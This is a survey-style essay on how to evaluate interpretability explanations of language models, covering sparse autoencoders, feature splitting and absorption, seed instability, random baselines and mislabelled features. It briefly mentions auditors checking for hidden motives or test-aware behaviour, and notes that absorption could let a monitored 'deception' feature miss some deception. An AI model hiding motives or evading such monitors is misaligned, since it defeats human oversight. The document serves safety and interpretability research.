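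An explanation's accuracy is the probability it gives to the observations researchers used to develop it, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives to later observations. An account of "coffee" built from 100 prompts may fit those prompts very well but fail on the next 100.

Co-explanation measures how well an explanation connects observations, beyond how well it predicts each of them separately:

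co-explanation = log( P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · … · P(xₙ | E)) )

Here E is the explanation and x₁ to xₙ are the observations. Suppose E does not predict whether a model will output "coffee" or "tea" on two breakfast prompts, but implies that one internal part determines both answers. Given E, each "coffee" might have a probability of 0.5, and two "coffees" together a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.25 if the answers were independent. The co-explanation is the natural logarithm of 0.45/0.25, or about 0.59. It would be 0 for an explanation under which the answers were independent.

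Simplicity is harder to define because there are several ways to measure it. Researchers can count the parts in an explanation, measure the length of its description, or find the length of the shortest program that would generate it. An explanation with three features that each take a page to describe has fewer parts than one with ten features that each take a line, but its description is longer. Training an SAE to use few active features favours explanations with few parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length reduced some problems with SAEs, including the unwanted splitting of one feature into several.

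A good explanation should also be hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. It should not be possible to rescue it from every awkward result with a small adjustment. They define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log P(x | E) − k(E)

where x is the data and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. With complexity in bits and logarithms to base 2, an exception that adds 10 bits is worth including only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. "This feature detects coffee, except in recipes" has to earn its exception in this way.

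The paper finds SAEs weak on this virtue. Some features have little effect on the model's output, so researchers can include or drop them almost freely. They can also enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuits do better as causal explanations, but researchers usually study each one alone and seldom check whether related tasks use the same parts of the model. None of the methods is good at finding general laws.

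Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, a way of evaluating explanations that other methods have produced. A researcher uses the explanation to prove mathematically that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy on a task. Running the model on every possible input would give the best guarantee but take the most computation. If the explanation captures the model's mechanism, the proof can skip much of that work and still guarantee an accuracy close to the model's real accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

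The virtues can conflict, as when more detail makes an explanation more accurate but less simple, and the framework has no fixed way to weigh them. Under the framework, usefulness on practical tasks is a form of fruitfulness, so DeepMind's proxy tasks could provide evidence about whether an explanation is true. This evidence can be weak, since a tool may work for reasons its inventors misunderstand.

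### One true explanation or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a unique, idealised explanation of a model's behaviour for researchers to find, based on the structures the model has learned. They call it the ur-explanation. Their argument adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's defence of scientific theories, which was that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true.

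They apply this reasoning first to trained networks, whose accurate predictions about new data would be miraculous if nothing inside the networks corresponded to the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of those networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and still holds when researchers intervene on the network, a failure to roughly match the ur-explanation would be a remarkable coincidence.

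When researchers search through many candidate explanations, it is less surprising if a false one passes a test by coincidence. Suppose 1 in 1,000 candidates is true, the true one always passes, and false ones pass 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 50 false ones would pass along with the true one. Passing is therefore strong evidence only if the test rejects nearly all false explanations. Even then, it suggests that an explanation is roughly true, but other explanations could be roughly true as well.

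Williams and colleagues hold the opposing view, explanatory pluralism, which allows several ways of dividing up a network for different purposes. Interpretability researchers have found that different SAEs divide the same activations into different features. Many treat this as a problem, but for a pluralist it is a problem only if there is a single correct division.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that the best explanation depends on what concepts the person who needs it already has and what they want to do. Somebody who wants to nudge a model towards shorter answers can accept a rougher explanation than somebody who has to guarantee its safety. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision.

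Each run of a model produces one definite series of activations, but people can correctly describe that series in many ways. In the tiny network, "it adds 1 and then doubles" is true, and so is the less detailed "it turns whole numbers into even numbers". "It doubles and then adds 2" is false as an account of the steps, whatever it is used for. Pluralism therefore cannot settle a conflict like the one between the two research teams, because if two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong.

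Agreement between methods can help, but Schuster and Boge warn that several methods may agree on a wrong answer. They want researchers to check that each method gives consistent explanations in similar cases before comparing it with others.

### Vehicles, contents and representation

Calling something a "coffee feature" makes a claim about what it represents. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal signal that carries information, from its content, the thing the signal stands for. In feature analysis, the feature is the vehicle and the concept is the content, but researchers often use "feature" for both. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* illustrates this confusion with an image classifier. Fur is a property of the image, and which part of the network carries information about fur is a separate question.

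Researchers might be right that a model represents coffee but wrong about which direction carries the information. They might also find a direction the model uses but misidentify what it stands for.

Correlation alone does not establish what an internal state represents. *Use and usability* (2026), a study of how several sciences use the word "representation", discusses cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Their activity carries information about edges in the image, small pieces of texture and boundaries between objects. If carrying information were enough for representation, the cells would represent all of these at once. Correlation also gives no grounds for calling a representation mistaken.

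Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property in a given task:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property, so a probe can read it from them.
- Use: the model uses that information for the task, so removing it makes the model perform worse.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can get the property wrong, so a suitable change to them makes the rest of the model treat an input as having the property when it does not.

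Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some part of the model represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

The criteria also help with a feature that is active on both "coffee" and "coffin". It carries information about the drink, but also about the letters "coff". If the feature is active in a sentence about a funeral and makes the word "mug" more likely there, that would suggest that it stands for the drink and misrepresents the coffin. If it only helps the model spell the word, its content is more likely the letters. If later layers don't use it for either word, it fails the criterion of use, even if the label "coffee" fits well.

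Freiesleben (2023) gives two similar criteria in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. A part that represents addition should be active whenever the model adds, and without it the model should fail at sums it could do before. Freiesleben concluded that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts but do not represent them in single units. Many units that were supposed to represent concepts were only weakly active on them and did not play the concepts' roles in predictions. Cammarata's and Tigges's results from 2026 are better evidence that single neurons can represent concepts than Freiesleben had.

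Harding does not offer the three criteria as a strict definition, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two aspects of them. The criteria apply to one task at a time, so a feature that represents coffee when the model recommends drinks might not count as representing it when the model translates a menu. This makes behaviour across tasks harder to explain. The paper also leaves out misrepresentation, on the grounds that whether a representation is correct does not explain anything by itself. That may be a good reason to leave misrepresentation out of a definition, but it is still a useful test because it can distinguish between possible contents when correlation cannot, as in the coffin example.

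### Turning the standards into tests

Lamsiyah and colleagues set out how much evidence different claims about a feature need. Here are their standards, with coffee as the example:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: the feature is active on coffee | The label fits a selection of texts that activate the feature | The label predicts activity on new texts, both with and without coffee | The label also works on near misses, such as tea, and does not fit similar features |
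| Prediction: the feature shows which reviews are about cafés | The feature correlates with the answer in the training data | It works on new data and is compared with a relevant baseline | It works on other kinds of text, rival methods get the same labels, and researchers rule out leaked answers and confounding |
| Mechanistic role: the feature helped to produce "coffee" | The feature was active, or the output changed in a test with poor controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Researchers also vary the meaning of the prompt, control for reconstruction error and test other routes to the answer |
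| Task control: turning the feature down stops talk of coffee | A few chosen examples succeed | It beats a baseline, and researchers check for effects on other abilities | It competes with equally well-tuned methods, and researchers test its robustness, side effects and persistence |

By these standards, Tigges and colleagues' test of neuron labels against random text provided moderate evidence for the labels.

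The right test also depends on the goal. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one project that strengthened information about language to control which language a model wrote in, and another that removed the same kind of information so that a search tool could match texts across languages.

The table gives standards for separate claims but does not show how to get from a feature to a mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose six principles for this, drawn partly from the history of neuroscience:

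- Ask how much a result depends on the measurement. Changing how researchers corrupt an activation, or how they score the effect, can change which parts seem to matter.
- Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can read information about a task from a population of neurons even after they exclude the neurons that respond selectively to it. A search limited to selective neurons would miss this.
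- Separate information that is present from information that the system uses. Researchers can read the category of an object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.
- Separate causal relevance from causal role, since showing that a part matters does not show what it does.
- Separate the roles of the parts from their organisation. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover in time. This suggested that each side could restore the other, which nobody could have learned from one side alone.
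- Look for what stays the same under different conditions, then reconsider the choice of unit. Some circuits keep the same algorithm in models of different sizes while the components that carry it out change.

The last principle leads back to the choice of unit, so a researcher who starts with a single coffee feature may find that a group of features is a better explanation. Hu and colleagues do not expect one study to follow all six principles. The principles are most useful for finding the step an argument has skipped, as when someone finds information about coffee in an activation and concludes that it caused the answer.

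### What a researcher, an auditor and an applicant need

Schuster and Boge describe a trade-off between detail and ease of understanding. An engineer looking for a fault needs an explanation that stays close to the computation, while someone deciding whether to trust a single answer is usually better off with a simpler one.

A researcher studying why a model answers "coffee" wants a mechanism that also applies to other prompts and perhaps to other models. An auditor may not care how the model chooses drinks, but needs to know whether it has a hidden motive or behaves differently when it recognises a test. A partial explanation that exposes one dangerous mechanism can be more useful to the auditor than a complete explanation of a harmless one.

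A person affected by a decision needs a different kind of explanation. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications and rejects someone near the bottom. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), gives people in this position a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

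artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date of application for this right, but a later amendment complicates when it will start to matter in practice. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The law firm DLA Piper lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems under Annex III, which include many systems used in employment, education and access to essential services.

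Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is not in the chapter that contains the main requirements for high-risk systems. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions the Omnibus did not delay apply from 2 August 2026, so Article 86 appears to have kept its original date. But it covers systems whose main obligations do not start until December 2027, and it is open to dispute whether a rejected applicant can rely on the right before then.

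Article 86 does not require the employer to describe features, neurons or circuits. The employer might explain that the model ranked 50 applications by relevant experience, that the applicant's came 40th, and that a manager rejected everyone below tenth place. The applicant could understand this and decide whether to challenge it. It would not count as a mechanistic explanation under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, because it is mostly about the procedure around the model.

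The explanation could also be false. The model may have marked the applicant down for a two-year gap in employment, even though the employer had told it to rank by experience. The employer could test this without looking at the model's activations, by filling the gap in the application and running the model again. If the ranking changed, the explanation would have left out a main factor in the decision, however clear it seemed to the applicant.

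## Whether features belong to the model or to the method

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ontic condition requires the parts named in an explanation to exist in the network. Training an SAE cannot guarantee this, because an SAE produces a dictionary from any activations it is trained on. Some of its features may be parts that the model uses, while others may depend on the size of the dictionary, the sparsity penalty or the SAE's random starting weights. Researchers have tried to tell them apart by changing these choices and checking which features stay the same.

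### Splitting and absorption

The smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1 million features, had one feature for San Francisco. The 4-million-feature dictionary had two, and the 34-million-feature dictionary had eleven, each for something more specific about the city. Researchers call this splitting. Claude was the same each time, so the number of San Francisco features depends at least partly on the dictionary.

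Splitting is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wanted a single "starts with L" feature could easily find both and combine them.

The same team found a more troublesome effect, which they named absorption. One feature in a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B seemed to stand for words that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and an ordinary probe found the first letter in the model's activations. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount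 of the S information. Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S component from the feature's direction.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features need entries of 1 and 1, which add to 2. One feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with a single entry of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the combined feature, which has the smaller penalty. The general S feature must then stay inactive on "short", or the decoder would add the S direction twice.

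Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, more general one, the SAE merged both directions into the specific concept's feature, and the general concept's feature didn't activate when both were present. The team found the same effect, absorption, in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and larger and sparser SAEs had more of it. A developer who monitors a general "deception" feature could therefore miss a kind of deception that has its own feature, and enlarging the SAE could make this more likely.

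### The search for canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller ones).

Researchers tested whether dictionaries were complete by moving features from larger ones into smaller ones and measuring the reconstruction error. Some additions increased the error because the smaller dictionary already held the same information, but others reduced it. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while a dictionary with 768 features had no similar feature. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on text where this feature was active than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher. Larger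 dictionaries therefore find new concepts as well as splitting old ones.

To test whether features are atomic, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the components accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

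Combined features like this one can arise in the same way as absorption. A network might represent three colours and three shapes separately, and a dictionary with six features could describe any coloured shape using two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

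Leask and colleagues do not rule out canonical units, but they think finding them will take a different method. In the meantime, they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. Their study used two fairly small models and smaller dictionaries than Anthropic's.

### Training the same dictionary again

Researchers choose a dictionary's size for a reason, but the random seed, a number that sets the SAE's starting weights, is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can learn substantially different features.

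Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature recurs across SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, and counted two features as a match if their directions had a dot product of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. About 52 percent of features were stable, with a match in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent were unstable, with a match in 5 percent or fewer.

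Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable features usually described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often stood for phrases, grammatical roles or broader topics.

Longer training lowered the unstable share only to about 8 percent. Those results came from TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active. Changing the SAE's design helped more. With the older sparsity penalty and a similar number of active features, only 0.3 percent were unstable, but the SAE explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 89 percent. A researcher can therefore get nearly the same dictionary every time by accepting a worse reconstruction, so stability alone does not make a dictionary better.

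Although the unstable features' individual directions changed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same subspace (a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions), so they were not just noise. Similarly, two surveyors could agree on where a floor is but draw different axes on it, and either set of axes would locate every point.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions. The directions for 80 of them were scattered through the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If something similar happens in GPT-2, the model determines the subspace, but the axes within it depend on the SAE. The authors caution that this may not explain every unstable feature. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is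 also much less specific than a plane, since its effective size is about 60 percent of the layer's dimensions.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A feature that reappears with every seed could still be wrong if all the SAEs make the same mistake. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The most common features appeared in about 6 percent of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. The researchers gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and set it to the correct sparsity.

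All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. An SAE can reconstruct the data well while missing nearly all the rare features, because the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature activity. When the researchers made all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200.

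In the second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations but held some of their parts at or near random values. One version had fixed random feature directions. Another could adjust its directions only slightly, keeping a dot product of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third had fixed random encoder weights, so training could change only the decoder and each feature's activation threshold.

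The team compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on four measures. Interpretability was how accurately GPT-4o-mini could use a feature's label to tell which passages activated it. Here the best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. The other measures were explained variance, probing and causal editing. Probing tested how well a single feature could detect a concept such as a person's profession, with guessing at 0.5. Causal editing tested whether changing features could make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while it still had Parisians speaking French. The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

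| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparisons, such as 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, use the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline came close on all of them. Across two models and three layers, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better causal editing in 20. These improvements are much smaller than one would expect if the scores measured the discovery of true features.

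The baselines are also only partly random. An SAE with random directions can still learn when each feature should be active, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on that. With a random encoder, about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Even a direction held near its random start can move toward a concept's direction. It can keep a dot product of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with the concept's direction, while two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.02. Good scores for the baseline that holds directions near their start may therefore partly reflect learning.

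### Dictionaries for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They trained SAEs on trained models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with correctly and incorrectly marked tokens.

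In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random numbers each time the token appeared. This suggests that the labels mostly depended on a consistent link between a token and its activation. A random network preserves that link because "coffee" always enters it as the same list of numbers. An SAE can then learn a feature for the word, and the label "the word coffee" will be accurate even though the model has learned nothing about coffee.

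The features did differ in a way the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, features at every depth were active on only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues also found a difference when they retrained with different seeds. For a random GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although the labels could still score highly.

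These experiments show that a high average score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found what the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. We can also learn little about any particular feature from the averages. An untrained model could easily have produced a feature for the word "bridge", but it could hardly have produced Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was activated by different languages and by pictures, because nothing in a random network would connect those inputs.

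### What a dictionary leaves out

Even a dictionary of real features would be incomplete. The best SAEs in these studies explained 85–90 percent of the variance, and the rest is unlabeled reconstruction error. The "make sure" example shows that some of the error consists of concepts a larger dictionary would include. But Chanin and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which part of the error could not be broken down linearly.

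Reconstruction error can also distort experiments. A researcher who changes a feature and passes the rebuilt activation on to the next layer has deleted the error as well, so the output may change for either reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z is the original code and z′ is the edited one. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. This isolates the effect of the edit, but the model still uses information that the dictionary does not describe.

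Some concepts may also not fit the idea of one direction per concept. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features whose combined activations arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. If the model worked out which day comes three days after Thursday by moving three-sevenths of the way around the circle, a list of seven features named after the days would leave out the circular arrangement it used.

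A dictionary could cover such a circle with four, seven or fifty features, and none of these would be the single correct number. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) similarly argues that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of features, so we should expect different seeds to give different sets. On this account, some of the instability comes from using single directions to describe a concept that has several dimensions.

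### When several explanations fit

The problem also arises outside SAEs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that a computer could search through the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

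The researchers first looked for circuits that gave the right answers on their own. They found 85, and could interpret each as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from two possible procedures and searched for neurons that matched the steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons had the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 matches, including some for each procedure.

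As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. A language model is far larger than these networks and also performs far more tasks, so the results do not show whether its explanations would be more or less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

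Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues can accept much of this. Representing San Francisco with one feature or with eleven is like drawing maps at different scales, and two sets of axes for the same subspace describe the same activations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists also use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

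But some failures in these studies produce false descriptions. "This feature is active on words that start with S" is wrong at any scale, because the feature is not active on "short". It would also be wrong to attribute a feature to training if an SAE finds it just as easily in an untrained network.

Further experiments could show how much of a dictionary belongs to the model. A feature that the model uses should reappear when researchers change the seed, the dictionary size and the type of SAE, and it should disappear when they randomise the model. Neurons pass the first test automatically, because finding them doesn't require training a second network. If only a subspace stays the same across such changes, Hu and colleagues would reconsider using the single feature as the unit of analysis. A feature could also recur because of the method, since every SAE with a sparsity penalty might combine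 the same two concepts. Korznikov and colleagues therefore suggest training their random baselines alongside any new type of SAE, with several seeds, and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each measure.

Intervening on activations could help settle whether the axes within a shared subspace matter. Researchers could push the activations by the same amount along one SAE's feature directions, along another's, and along random directions in the same subspace. If later layers responded distinctively only to the first SAE's directions, that SAE would have found something the other SAE missed. If every direction had a similar kind of effect, and its size changed smoothly as the direction turned, the subspace would belong to the model, but its division into individual features would come from the method.

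## Whether a feature's label says what the feature does

A feature that belongs to the model can still have the wrong label. People who use a large dictionary of features mostly read its labels, so a wrong label can mislead them even if the dictionary is good. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a label as a hypothesis about how a feature behaves, which researchers can test on texts the labeller never saw.

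### A coffee feature in three languages

Ronge and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 3.1 8B to see whether Anthropic's results held for another model. They used a public set of 32 dictionaries, one for each layer, with about 32,000 features each. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

Some of the labels described their features well. The team wrote a passage about a café and machine-translated it into German and Japanese. A feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in all three languages, except a few such as "ristretto". The team also wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a man sipping a cappuccino, and the feature's average activation rose with each level.

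More abstract labels also matched what their features did. A feature for hypothetical statements was most active on "have" after "would", and less active on "could have" and "would be". A feature for regret and mourning was strongly active on "grief" and "sorrow" and weakly active on "aching". Amplifying these features changed the model's text in the way their labels suggested.

### Where the labels failed

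A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". A feature for Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was active on text about a photographer adjusting a camera to get the right exposure.

Ronge and colleagues think that features for strings of letters undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. But anyone can understand the "coff" feature once it is described correctly, so this example is clearer evidence against the label than against that claim. The label would mislead an auditor who used the feature to check whether a model was representing coffee.

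Other labels were roughly right but did not distinguish a feature from its neighbours. Layer 18 had five coffee features, and for each the team chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label especially well. They then measured how active all five features were on each list, adjusting for differences in their usual strength:

| Label that the words were chosen to fit | Score of the feature with that label | Highest score on the list |
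|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 (coffee-related experiences) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02 (the same feature) |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 (cafés and coffee culture) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18 (the same feature) |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 (coffee and related terms) |

Only two of the five features scored highest on their own list. On the list for coffee's cultural significance, the general coffee feature scored higher than the feature with that label.

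Across all 32 layers, more than 150 features had labels that mentioned coffee. Three of them, in different layers, had the same label, "references to coffee", but were active on different parts of the same text, so a label is not enough to identify a feature. Such differences can arise because researchers train each layer's SAE separately, and nothing makes the features match across layers.

One feature was labelled as references to climate change but was active on 96.67 percent of all tokens. If one token in 1,000 comes from text about climate change, such text makes up only about 0.1 percent of the tokens that activate the feature. The labeller may have relied on a few striking examples. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the strongest activations tend to be specific but miss the weaker ones, while labels written from the whole range can be too vague to be useful.

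Ronge's team chose these examples from one model, one set of dictionaries and one labelling procedure. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on LessWrong, gives a rough estimate of how often labels fail in another model. In a manual check of the labels of the first 50 features in a dictionary for Gemma-2, 38 percent were judged to have failed. With only 50 features, the sampling error is about 13 points either way. Some of the failed labels were correct but hard to read, so fewer than 38 percent were false or misleading.

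### The feature, the label or the test

When a label and a feature's behaviour don't match, the label may be wrong, the feature may have no single meaning, or the test may be unsuitable. Researchers can often find the cause by changing one of these while keeping the others the same:

| Fault | Evidence for it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A new label predicts the same feature's activity much better | The "coff" feature |
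| Feature | People see no common pattern, and every label fails | The "climate change" feature |
| Test | The result changes with the test texts or the scoring model, although the feature and label stay the same | The "wine and coffee" feature |

The wine and coffee feature scored poorly on the list of words because most of them lacked the context that activates it. Ronge's team later found that it was inactive on "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" or "drank". But it was also active on "cup of poison", so its label was wrong too.

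The scoring model can also distort a test. In their 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the scoring model's skill at finding patterns instead of the quality of the label. Researchers could check this by giving the scoring model a different feature's label. If the score barely dropped, the original score would be poor evidence for the original label.

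Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested features without using labels. They showed a person five short passages, four of which activated a feature, and asked which one did not. People chose correctly 65 percent of the time on average across 56 features, and 78 percent of the time when the activations were strongest. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Their accuracy was above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so a language model could do most of this testing.

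If people can find the intruder but a label scores badly, the label or the scoring model is probably at fault. If people can't find it, the feature may have no meaning that they recognise. The study is limited because its authors were the human judges and its language model had only 135 million weights. The intruders also came from texts that activated other features, and most of these texts would have been on unrelated subjects. A person could therefore pass the test for the "coff" feature while believing it stood for coffee.

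### New labels for the same features

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared different labels for the same features, using the same public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B as Ronge's team. A language model wrote texts to fit each label, and the researchers measured what share of the texts triggered the feature. In one layer, the share was 34 percent for the default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, 56 percent for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58 percent for labels by a labeller the team had trained for the task. Because only the labels changed, many of the failures came from the labels. Most of the improvement came from using a stronger model to write them.

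The team trained its labeller on feedback from Llama, the model under study. The labeller, which started as a copy of Llama, received a feature's direction and proposed several labels. Another language model wrote texts for each label, and the researchers ran these through Llama and recorded the feature's highest activation. They then trained the labeller to prefer labels whose texts activated the feature strongly over plausible labels whose texts did not, and repeated the process once.

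In one case, GPT-5 labelled a feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but text written from that label did not activate it. The trained labeller labelled the same feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence listing such titles activated it strongly. But the feature may respond to "Hates" in any context, in which case the sentence would still have activated it. A test that only checks whether text written from a label activates the feature cannot detect a label that is too narrow.

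### Searching for counterexamples

A label can be too broad and predict activity where there is none, or too narrow and miss activity elsewhere. Ordinary scoring often fails to detect either error. Suppose a scoring model is given 100 passages that activate the "coff" feature, 95 about coffee and five about coffins, and 100 random passages that mention neither. The false label "references to coffee" classifies 195 of the 200 correctly, or 97.5 percent, and the right label would score only slightly higher, at 100 percent.

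Labels match features less well when the test texts are harder. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select sentences that closely resemble a feature's activating texts but do not activate it. They use these sentences to expose labels that are too broad and to show that existing scoring methods were biased. They also split labels into components, so that a feature with two meanings can have both in its label, and revise the labels step by step. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of revision with an AI agent that proposes several labels for a feature, designs experiments to test them and rewrites them based on the results.

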